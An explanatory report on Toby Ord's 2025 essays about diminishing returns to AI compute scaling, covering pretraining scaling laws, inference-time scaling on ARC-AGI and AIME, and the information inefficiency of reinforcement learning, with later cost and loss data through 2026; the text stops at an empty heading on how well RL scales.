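# Toby Ord's 2025 essays on diminishing returns to AI scaling

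## Three ways of adding compute, and "The Scaling Paradox"

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published three essays on how much AI developers gain from adding computing power. Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University and the author of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future. Forethought, a research organisation he is affiliated with, says he has thought about the effects of AI for close to two decades and has advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations. "The Scaling Paradox" came out on 13 January 2025 and "Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart" on 21 January. "The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models" followed later that year.

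Each essay examines one use of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to a score for the result. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer, and a developer can use more compute here too, for instance by letting the model write out more reasoning first. The developer pays for pretraining and RL once and can spread that cost over everyone who uses the model, but inference adds a new cost with every question.

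Much of the evidence takes the form of power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If a model's error varies as compute to the power −0.5, for example, each halving of the error requires four times as much compute. The closer the exponent is to zero, the larger the multiple of compute each halving requires. Researchers usually plot power laws on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). If both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. If only the horizontal axis, showing compute, is logarithmic, a straight line means that equal improvements need ever larger additions of compute.

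### The argument from the exponent

*The Scaling Paradox* rests mainly on a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and found that it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Their charts use logarithmic axes, each stretched so that the lines run from one corner of the frame to the other. This looks like steady progress, but Ord points out that the steepness of the lines on the page doesn't show how quickly loss falls. According to the axis labels, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ in the chart's units.

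The exponent gives the same answer. Ord defines accuracy, *a*, as 1 divided by the loss, so that accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Turned round, the compute *C* needed for a given accuracy is

C = k × a²⁰

where *k* is a constant. Doubling accuracy, which is the same as halving the loss, multiplies compute by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. For training data and for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) Ord gives exponents of 11 and 13, which make a halving cost roughly 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Computer scientists roughly class a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice seldom exceed 3.

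Ord puts training compute at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of about 70 times at each step. Users could clearly see the improvement each time. Ord replies that in any other walk of life people would expect to see an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources. By this report's calculation, with an exponent of 0.05, using 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19 per cent.

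### Does better software change the exponent?

Better algorithms also contributed to progress. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give twelvefold annual growth in "effective" compute. Ord accepts that better algorithms helped, but argues that they only lower the constant *k* and leave the exponent of 20 unchanged. He says researchers who keep reducing the constant in an exponential-time algorithm do not get credit for great progress.

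That comparison understates the effect of a saving that repeats every year. If compute grows fourfold annually, a million-fold increase takes ten years. If effective compute grows twelvefold annually, the same increase takes about five and a half years, even though the exponent is unchanged.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to the threefold figure, all between about three- and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, however, allows for tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

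Ord's claim that improvements change only the constant in the scaling law is too strong, because some save more at larger scale and so raise the effective exponent too. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports experiments on innovations from 2012 to 2023 in which the efficiency gains grew as the models used more compute. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the idea with invented numbers, in which a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP might save a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Under Kaplan's law, these numbers would raise the effective exponent from 0.05 to about 0.056, and halving the loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million. Even so, with one such innovation, returns would still diminish very steeply on these numbers.

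Much of the saving may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction was about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is slower than the rate Ord used. Patel and Han caution against dismissing the model work, suggesting that its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by removing instabilities and memory limits. If they are right, some of what Ord counts as spending on compute was possible only because of research.

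### How far the result depends on the measure

The factor of a million applies to one definition of accuracy, and other definitions give quite different factors. The calculations under this heading are this report's own; neither Ord nor the scaling-law papers present them in this form.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is guessing among. A loss of 6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 403, and a loss of 3 to about 20. The same million-fold increase in compute that halves the loss from 6 to 3 therefore cuts the perplexity 20-fold, so the returns look much better when measured by perplexity.

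Returns still diminish if we measure progress by perplexity, because each successive halving takes a larger multiple of compute. Under Kaplan's law, halving the perplexity takes about 12 times the compute for a model that starts at a loss of 6, and about 190 times for one that starts at 3.

A larger change comes from the floor. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even for a perfect reader, so loss cannot fall to zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling law, named after the model they trained with it, which includes this limit:

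L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the floor. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute, *C*, is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. If a developer splits a compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the two shrinking terms combine into one, and the law becomes *L* = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−κ), where *K* is a constant and κ = αβ/(α + β). The published values make κ about 0.154, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/κ), or about 91, times the compute.

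| What improves | Law used | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss halves | Kaplan | about 1,000,000 times |
| Perplexity halves, starting from a loss of 6 | Kaplan | about 12 times |
| Perplexity halves, starting from a loss of 3 | Kaplan | about 190 times |
| Loss above the floor halves | Chinchilla | about 91 times |

On the last of these measures, a 70-fold step of the kind that separated GPT-3 from GPT-2 removes nearly half of the loss that remained to be removed. (The real models did not divide their budgets in the Chinchilla way, so this is only a rough guide to them.)

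Ord notes that the Chinchilla paper's curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on logarithmic axes but flattens out, and he concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. The paper's formula produces such a bend by itself, because it includes a floor. The local exponent for total loss drops from about 0.080 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 0.042 at 10²¹ FLOP, while the exponent for loss above the floor stays at 0.154. Ord is right about total loss, but the flattening need not mean that models are getting worse at learning what can be learned. It could arise because the floor, a fixed amount of loss that no model can remove, makes up a growing share of the total. This explanation fits the curve but isn't proven, because Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a floor when they chose the formula and inferred its height from models whose loss was well above it.

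Every row of the table still shows diminishing returns, and none measures what people want from a model. A ninety-fold increase in compute for one halving is large by ordinary standards, but the industry had already made increases of roughly that size twice in a row.

### Why scaling can still be worth it

Ord writes that progress per year has been impressive but progress per unit of resource has been poor, and that both are possible because spending rose so fast. He considers quadrupling infrastructure every year a remarkable feat of logistics, but says it should be counted as a cost. He does not conclude that the laboratories were foolish. On his account, early believers in scaling such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei saw that there was room to spend much more. A big company could afford even a system thousands of times more expensive than the largest experiment of the day, and the system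 might repay its cost if it could replace a large part of human labour.

His other reason is that the essay's poor exponents describe technical metrics, and real-world value may rise much faster than those metrics improve. A modest fall in loss could turn a model from a curiosity into a product, and financial returns might even grow faster than the compute used. Scaling might also produce models that can improve their own design. Ord ends by arguing that humans reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. Whoever found one could apply it at once in the enormous data centres built for inefficient scaling.

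Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, accepts the diminishing returns and asks what keeps them affordable. He reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work the model's mathematics calls for, and separates it from the energy needed to carry that work out. Energy equals logical compute divided by efficiency, and better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, sparser models and better-run systems can all raise efficiency without touching the law. If efficiency doubles *r* times a year on a constant annual budget of physical resources, the loss above the floor after *t* years, as a fraction of where it began, is

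X(t) = [1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2)]^(−κ)

Lu plots this with κ = 0.063. Over ten years, the formula gives a fall of about 14 per cent if efficiency never improves, 25 per cent if it doubles every two years, and 31 per cent if it doubles every sixteen months, the pace an earlier study estimated for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

Those falls are small, which is Ord's point, and he treats a lower constant as a minor consolation. Lu instead argues that progress under a power law comes from lowering the constant again and again, much as the chip industry organised itself around repeated doublings under Moore's law. Lu's paper contains no new measurements. It sets out a condition for scaling to continue, which engineers may or may not keep meeting.

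### Pretraining after 2025

Ord came to think that pretraining had stalled, though outsiders could do little to check this because the leading laboratories kept their models' losses secret. In his later essays he looked elsewhere for the source of progress. In *Writing*, the list of shorter pieces on his website, he summarises one of them as showing that most recent gains in reasoning came from using more compute each time a model runs.

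That changed on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for loss as a common measure of progress between developers and released OpenAI's figures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

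Most of the fall came late. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little, and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3.

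The stall did occur while Ord was writing, at least in most of the models OpenAI released, and it ended early in 2026. Raschka takes the chart as support for his existing view that pretraining never plateaued. One result from the stall years supports this view, since GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Developers could apparently still lower the loss by scaling up in 2025, but OpenAI mostly did not do so.

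Ord himself suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports while doubting it. There are grounds for some care. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The company also changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made in the flat years and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. A larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss on a test made of code without any general improvement. Against the artefact theory, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's losses, which also fall over time. (He is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science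 officer.)

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what RL adds afterwards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capability.

A faster fall in loss contradicts Ord's view of returns only if each unit of compute reduced loss by more than the scaling laws predict. Better methods or a large enough increase in compute could also speed up the fall, and neither would change his exponent. Published accounts suggest that both played a part. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous reply to the METR analysis, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years,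 so it had a backlog of unused compute to draw on once it solved the problem. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research.

A rough calculation made for this report shows that the loss figures cannot settle the division. At the new rate, loss falls in one year from 0.91 to about 0.754. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, that fall would need some 43 times the effective compute, far more than the twelvefold annual growth that Ord cited. Under the Chinchilla exponent, it would need only 3.4 times if the floor for this code were zero, and about 23 times if the floor were 0.5. Neither exponent was fitted to OpenAI's code, and nobody knows where its floor lies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity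 as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself concedes. OpenAI plotted its losses against the date, but testing Ord's claim would require plotting them against training FLOP, as Raschka has asked.

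## "Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart": what longer thinking costs

As pretraining slowed, developers began to run their models for longer. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before answering. It previewed a successor, o3, that December. Ord compares the change to an employer giving staff more time for each task instead of paying for more years of training.

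*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) starts with the chart OpenAI published to launch o1. Its two panels show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for RL, which is the subject of Ord's third essay. The other plots it against the compute o1 used while answering. In both panels, the points rise in a nearly straight line. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

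### How to read the chart

Ord calls a chart of this kind a log-x chart. A straight line on it has the form

S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where *S* is the score, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points. On Ord's reading, accuracy in the inference panel rises from about 20 to about 80 per cent over a hundredfold increase, so *b* is about 30.

The familiar chart of Moore's law has a logarithmic vertical axis, running from a thousand transistors per chip to 50 billion, and evenly spaced years along the bottom. A straight line on that chart means exponential progress, but makes it look more modest than it was. On a log-x chart, costs grow exponentially instead, and a straight line makes the returns look better than they are. Ord notes that computer scientists often treat exponentially rising cost as a sign that a problem, or at least the current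 approach to it, is intractable.

How steeply returns diminish depends on the measure, as it did for pretraining. A score cannot pass 100 per cent, so the straight stretch is the middle of an S-curve. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) assume a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, when they relate benchmark scores to the logarithm of inference compute. On a logistic curve, the odds of success (problems solved divided by problems missed) follow a power law in compute. Going from 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the compute raises the odds 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. Each doubling of the odds then takes about three times the compute. Returns still diminish, but far less steeply than "exponential" suggests, and far less steeply than for pretraining loss, where the exponent is 0.05.

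### Would brute force do as well?

Simply repeating attempts at a problem also makes costs rise exponentially as the success rate improves. Ord compares o1 with the results in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. They ran language models tens, hundreds or thousands of times on each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On log-x charts, the share of problems solved also looked fairly close to a straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent.

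Repetition alone could produce such a line. If a model gets a problem right one time in ten, it will probably solve it within the first few dozen attempts, while a problem it gets right one time in a thousand will take a thousand attempts or more. If a benchmark has about as many problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of newly solved problems.

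The straight line in OpenAI's chart is therefore not evidence that o1 uses its extra compute cleverly. Ord's "educated guess" is that o1 does beat brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he says OpenAI's figures don't show by how much. Another reason to agree with him is that repeated sampling is useful only where someone can easily check which of the sampled answers is right, whereas o1 settles on one answer without a checker.

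### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI

OpenAI presented o3 with another log-x chart, showing scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. The versions of o1 on the chart scored at most 32 per cent. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. He called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

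Ord objects that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the low-compute version of o1, and the more expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. ARC Prize's chart put the more expensive run at about $3,000 a task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for about $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which presumably raised its score by an unknown amount. After connecting the points on the chart, Ord thought o3 was probably more efficient than o1, but he considered the chart only weak evidence for this.

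The more expensive run did look much like brute force. Ord (2025) calculated in an April thread that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages each time. That is about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The 172-fold increase in compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. The gain was small partly because o3 was already near the top of the S-curve. Measuring the odds of success allows for that, but the exponent relating odds to compute is still only about 0.16, compared with 0.6 for o1 on AIME. The two tests differ, so the comparison is loose.

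Later data support Ord's suspicion that spending explains part of the progress, though how much varies by test. Gundlach and colleagues found that, with the cost of running the test held constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

Ord's April thread discussed a change in the estimated cost of running o3. ARC Prize had noticed that its figure for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model. It decided to use o1-pro's price until OpenAI announced one for o3, which raised its published estimate for the cheaper run from $20 to $200 a task. ARC Prize no longer showed the more expensive run, but Ord inferred that the estimate for it had also risen tenfold, from $3,000 to $30,000. His arithmetic is sound,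 since 172 times $200 is $34,400, but both new estimates are based on the price of a different model, and later comparisons have used about $4,500 for the more expensive run.

On the revised chart, o3 sat barely above the trend for o1, and Ord thought the training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and clearly beat the trend.

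### What Ord would count as progress

A new model can improve on an old one by reaching the same score with less inference compute, which moves its whole curve to the left. Ord estimates that the finished o1 needed about a third as much compute as the preview version. As with pretraining, he regards a saving by a constant factor as a modest gain.

Ord would be more impressed by a steeper curve. His example is alpha-beta pruning, a technique used in game-playing programs. A basic program that looks *d* moves ahead, with *b* options at each move, has to examine about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, and at its best examines only about *b*^(*d*/2). With 30 options and six moves, that cuts 729 million positions to about 27,000. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but with half the exponent, so the line on a log-x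 chart is twice as steep. He also points to a METR chart of scores on machine-learning research tasks, where human experts improved much more steeply with extra time than any model METR had tested by late 2024.

The other improvement Ord looks for is a higher plateau, where a method that used to level off at 40 per cent on a benchmark now reaches 80. To show either kind of improvement, he says, developers should plot each model's performance at several levels of compute, alongside curves for brute force and for people. At the least, they should test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute.

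ARC Prize now does some of this. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's scores at different reasoning levels, and notes that the curves typically flatten as thinking time increases. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at both its "high" and "max" reasoning settings.

Plateaus can also move without a new model. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test in which the player must work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 in the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent for $19,000 in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Much of the gain came from the software around the model, whereas Ord's essay treats the curve as a property of the model itself.

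### Testing the forecast

In January 2025 Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year, combining a threefold annual gain from better algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from cheaper computing. At that rate a thousandfold fall would take five years, so he described o3 as a glimpse of what the same money should buy in 2030. Allowing for uncertainty, he guessed that AI would pass 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at human cost in less than six years.

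Most later estimates of the rate are higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, puts it very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. To reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. The reply attributes the decline to smaller models that learn by imitating larger ones, shorter chains of thought, better software for running models, and cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues found the same range using prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about threefold a year to algorithms, as Ord did, and the rest to hardware and competition.

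Roodman and Bye (2026) give a higher estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year, more slowly on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold) and faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Cottier and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a fall of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that this figure is for the price per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

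Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Quality-adjusted token prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's index follows posted prices across more than 3,000 models, while the other estimates concentrate on the best value available, which probably explains part of the gap. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the result by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline figure.

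The table shows how long a thousandfold fall in cost, from $3,000 to $3, would take at each rate. It also shows the time for a ten-thousandfold fall, which would be needed if the more expensive o3 run really cost $30,000.

| Annual fall in cost | Source of the rate | 1,000-fold fall | 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Zhu | 9.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 4 times | Ord's forecast | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
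| 5 times | Epoch AI, low end | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, high end | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye, average | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 75 times | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |

The cost per task fell faster than any rate in the table implies. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched o3's 87.5 per cent, at a cost that *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) presumes was about $44 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 88 per cent in December for about $12. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, scored over 90 per cent for about $2 and appears to have been the first model to meet Ord's condition. Two weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent for about 50 cents. That score also matches the best human result on record, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two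 people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

Ord's forecast came true about a year after he made it. His prediction of "less than six years" was correct, but his central estimate of five years was far too long. Even the 75-fold rate would have cut the cost only about 130-fold by the time Opus 4.6 appeared.

One reason the price fell so fast is that it started so inflated. Few buyers would have paid for 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, and later models did not need them. The cheaper o3 run is a fairer baseline. It scored about 75 per cent for $20 or $200 a task, depending on the estimate, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 49 cents, a fall of 40-fold or 400-fold in eleven months. Developers could also train on similar puzzles, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle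 elsewhere. But Skila AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Hit 77% on ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that the model also scored 77.1 per cent on the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, so familiarity with the old test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, fell 725-fold in under 18 months.

The cost of using AI models can rise even as the price of a given level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Ord later worked out what AI agents cost per hour.

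### When one expensive answer is enough

Ord's complaint about o3 depends on there being a person who will do the same puzzle for $3, and some problems have no such person. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A bill of $30,000 is absurd for a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old can solve in four minutes, but trivial for a result that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. If extra compute lets a model solve such a problem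 when it would otherwise fail, the flat slope of the log-x chart matters little to the buyer.

The inference used to find a proof is also a one-time cost, like training, rather than a recurring one, because everyone can use the proof once someone has found it. And since a computer can check a formal proof, even a method as crude as repeated sampling can work.

The objection is weaker as a guide to how much to spend. Nobody knows beforehand which open problems a larger run would solve, so the cost of a success has to include the failed runs. A problem that needs a million times more compute than anyone can afford can't be solved this way, however valuable the solution would be. Compute was also only part of what produced this proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude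 overtook him near the end.

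## "The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models" and its sequel

The other panel of OpenAI's o1 chart showed accuracy rising as the company spent more compute on RL. A developer pays for RL only once, so it looked like a possible successor to pretraining, which Ord thought had stalled. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which Ord published in September 2025 and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reposted in October, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it could be. RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pretraining does for the same compute. A month after publishing it, Ord wrote a sequel that estimated RL's returns from OpenAI's own charts.

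### Bits per token and bits per attempt

Ord measures information in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the real one. GPT-4 had about 100,000 possible tokens, so an untrained model could learn about 16 bits from each. A model that had learned only how common each token is could learn about 11. Later in training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

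He checks this against GPT-4's size. He assumes the model has 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weak support, since storing each parameter in 16 bits would roughly halve the figure without changing what the model had learned.

In RL on tasks that a computer can check, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed, which is at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, and an updated version used about 23,000. Longer tasks need far more. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, in one of its software test suites, and Ord guesses that about a million of these were output.

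At 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL offers at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, and pretraining offers 30,000 times as much. At a million tokens per attempt, the ratio is three million. Ord's summary gives a looser range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

### Why the success rate matters

RL reaches one bit per attempt only if the model succeeds half the time. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*. Seeing the right answer, as in pretraining, provides −log₂ *p* bits. Learning only whether an attempt passed provides, on average,

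H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |

When the model succeeds one time in a thousand, almost every attempt fails, and because failure is expected, it teaches the model next to nothing. Seeing the answer would provide almost 900 times as much information as pass-or-fail feedback. At a 99 per cent success rate, pass-or-fail feedback provides more information by this measure, but this is no real advantage, because anyone who sees the right answer also knows whether the attempt was right. Long attempts further reduce the information per token. A 10,000-token attempt at a one-in-a-thousand task yields about a millionth of a bit per token.

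Ord points out that a model also receives little information from practising tasks it nearly always gets right. This is a problem because many practical uses require success rates above 99 per cent.

Developers therefore select their problems. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a filter that makes up to 128 attempts at each problem and keeps problems with success rates between 10 and 80 per cent. An attempt at a problem in that range provides at least 0.47 bits. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model reached higher final scores when they permanently dropped problems it already solved at least 90 per cent of the time. Selection keeps each attempt close to its one-bit limit, but does not reduce the number of tokens an attempt takes.

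Ord attaches several caveats to the argument. His figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise RL's ceiling, and a 32-bit score would raise it to 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. Some bits are also worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while much of the internet's text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is nearly worthless. RL also lets a model practise correcting its false starts, a process that finished text seldom records.

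The last caveat is the most serious, because RL produced large gains with very few bits of information. Ord therefore needs to identify some other effect of the shortage.

### Depth without breadth

Ord's best guess is that RL makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds less general ability than pretraining did. His example is DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s, which became far better than people at Go or at individual Atari games. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another. In pretraining, a model instead trains on text about thousands of subjects its developers never had in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even OpenAI. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL, so a higher benchmark score will be weaker evidence of a model's abilities elsewhere.

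Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a partial test. It tracks four measures of progress: a general capabilities index, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time), a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks. On the first three, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and scores rose two to three times as fast among those models as among the others. Progress on WeirdML V2 continued at its old rate. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used RL to train models for such conditions.

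That is what Ord's hypothesis predicts, but one exception is weak evidence. The WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, too little to detect a modest acceleration. WeirdML is also a programming test, so its result is more about unusual working conditions than unfamiliar subjects. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, and none shows what happened in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

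Controlled experiments test transfer more directly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a reasoning task far from its training problems, rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. The average number of methods Qwen used per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about an eighth of its answers used a method absent from its 16 attempts before RL.

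RL in a narrow field can therefore improve other skills, but unpredictably. The same experiments cast doubt on Ord's explanation. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate worked solutions, which damaged their other abilities more widely than RL did. Worked solutions supply information at every token, so too little information can't have caused that damage. The narrow choice of training problems is a simpler explanation, and developers can train on a wider range of problems. Microsoft AI found that science and mathematics problems improved its model's work as a software agent, while agent tasks neither helped nor harmed its science and mathematics.

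### How well RL scales

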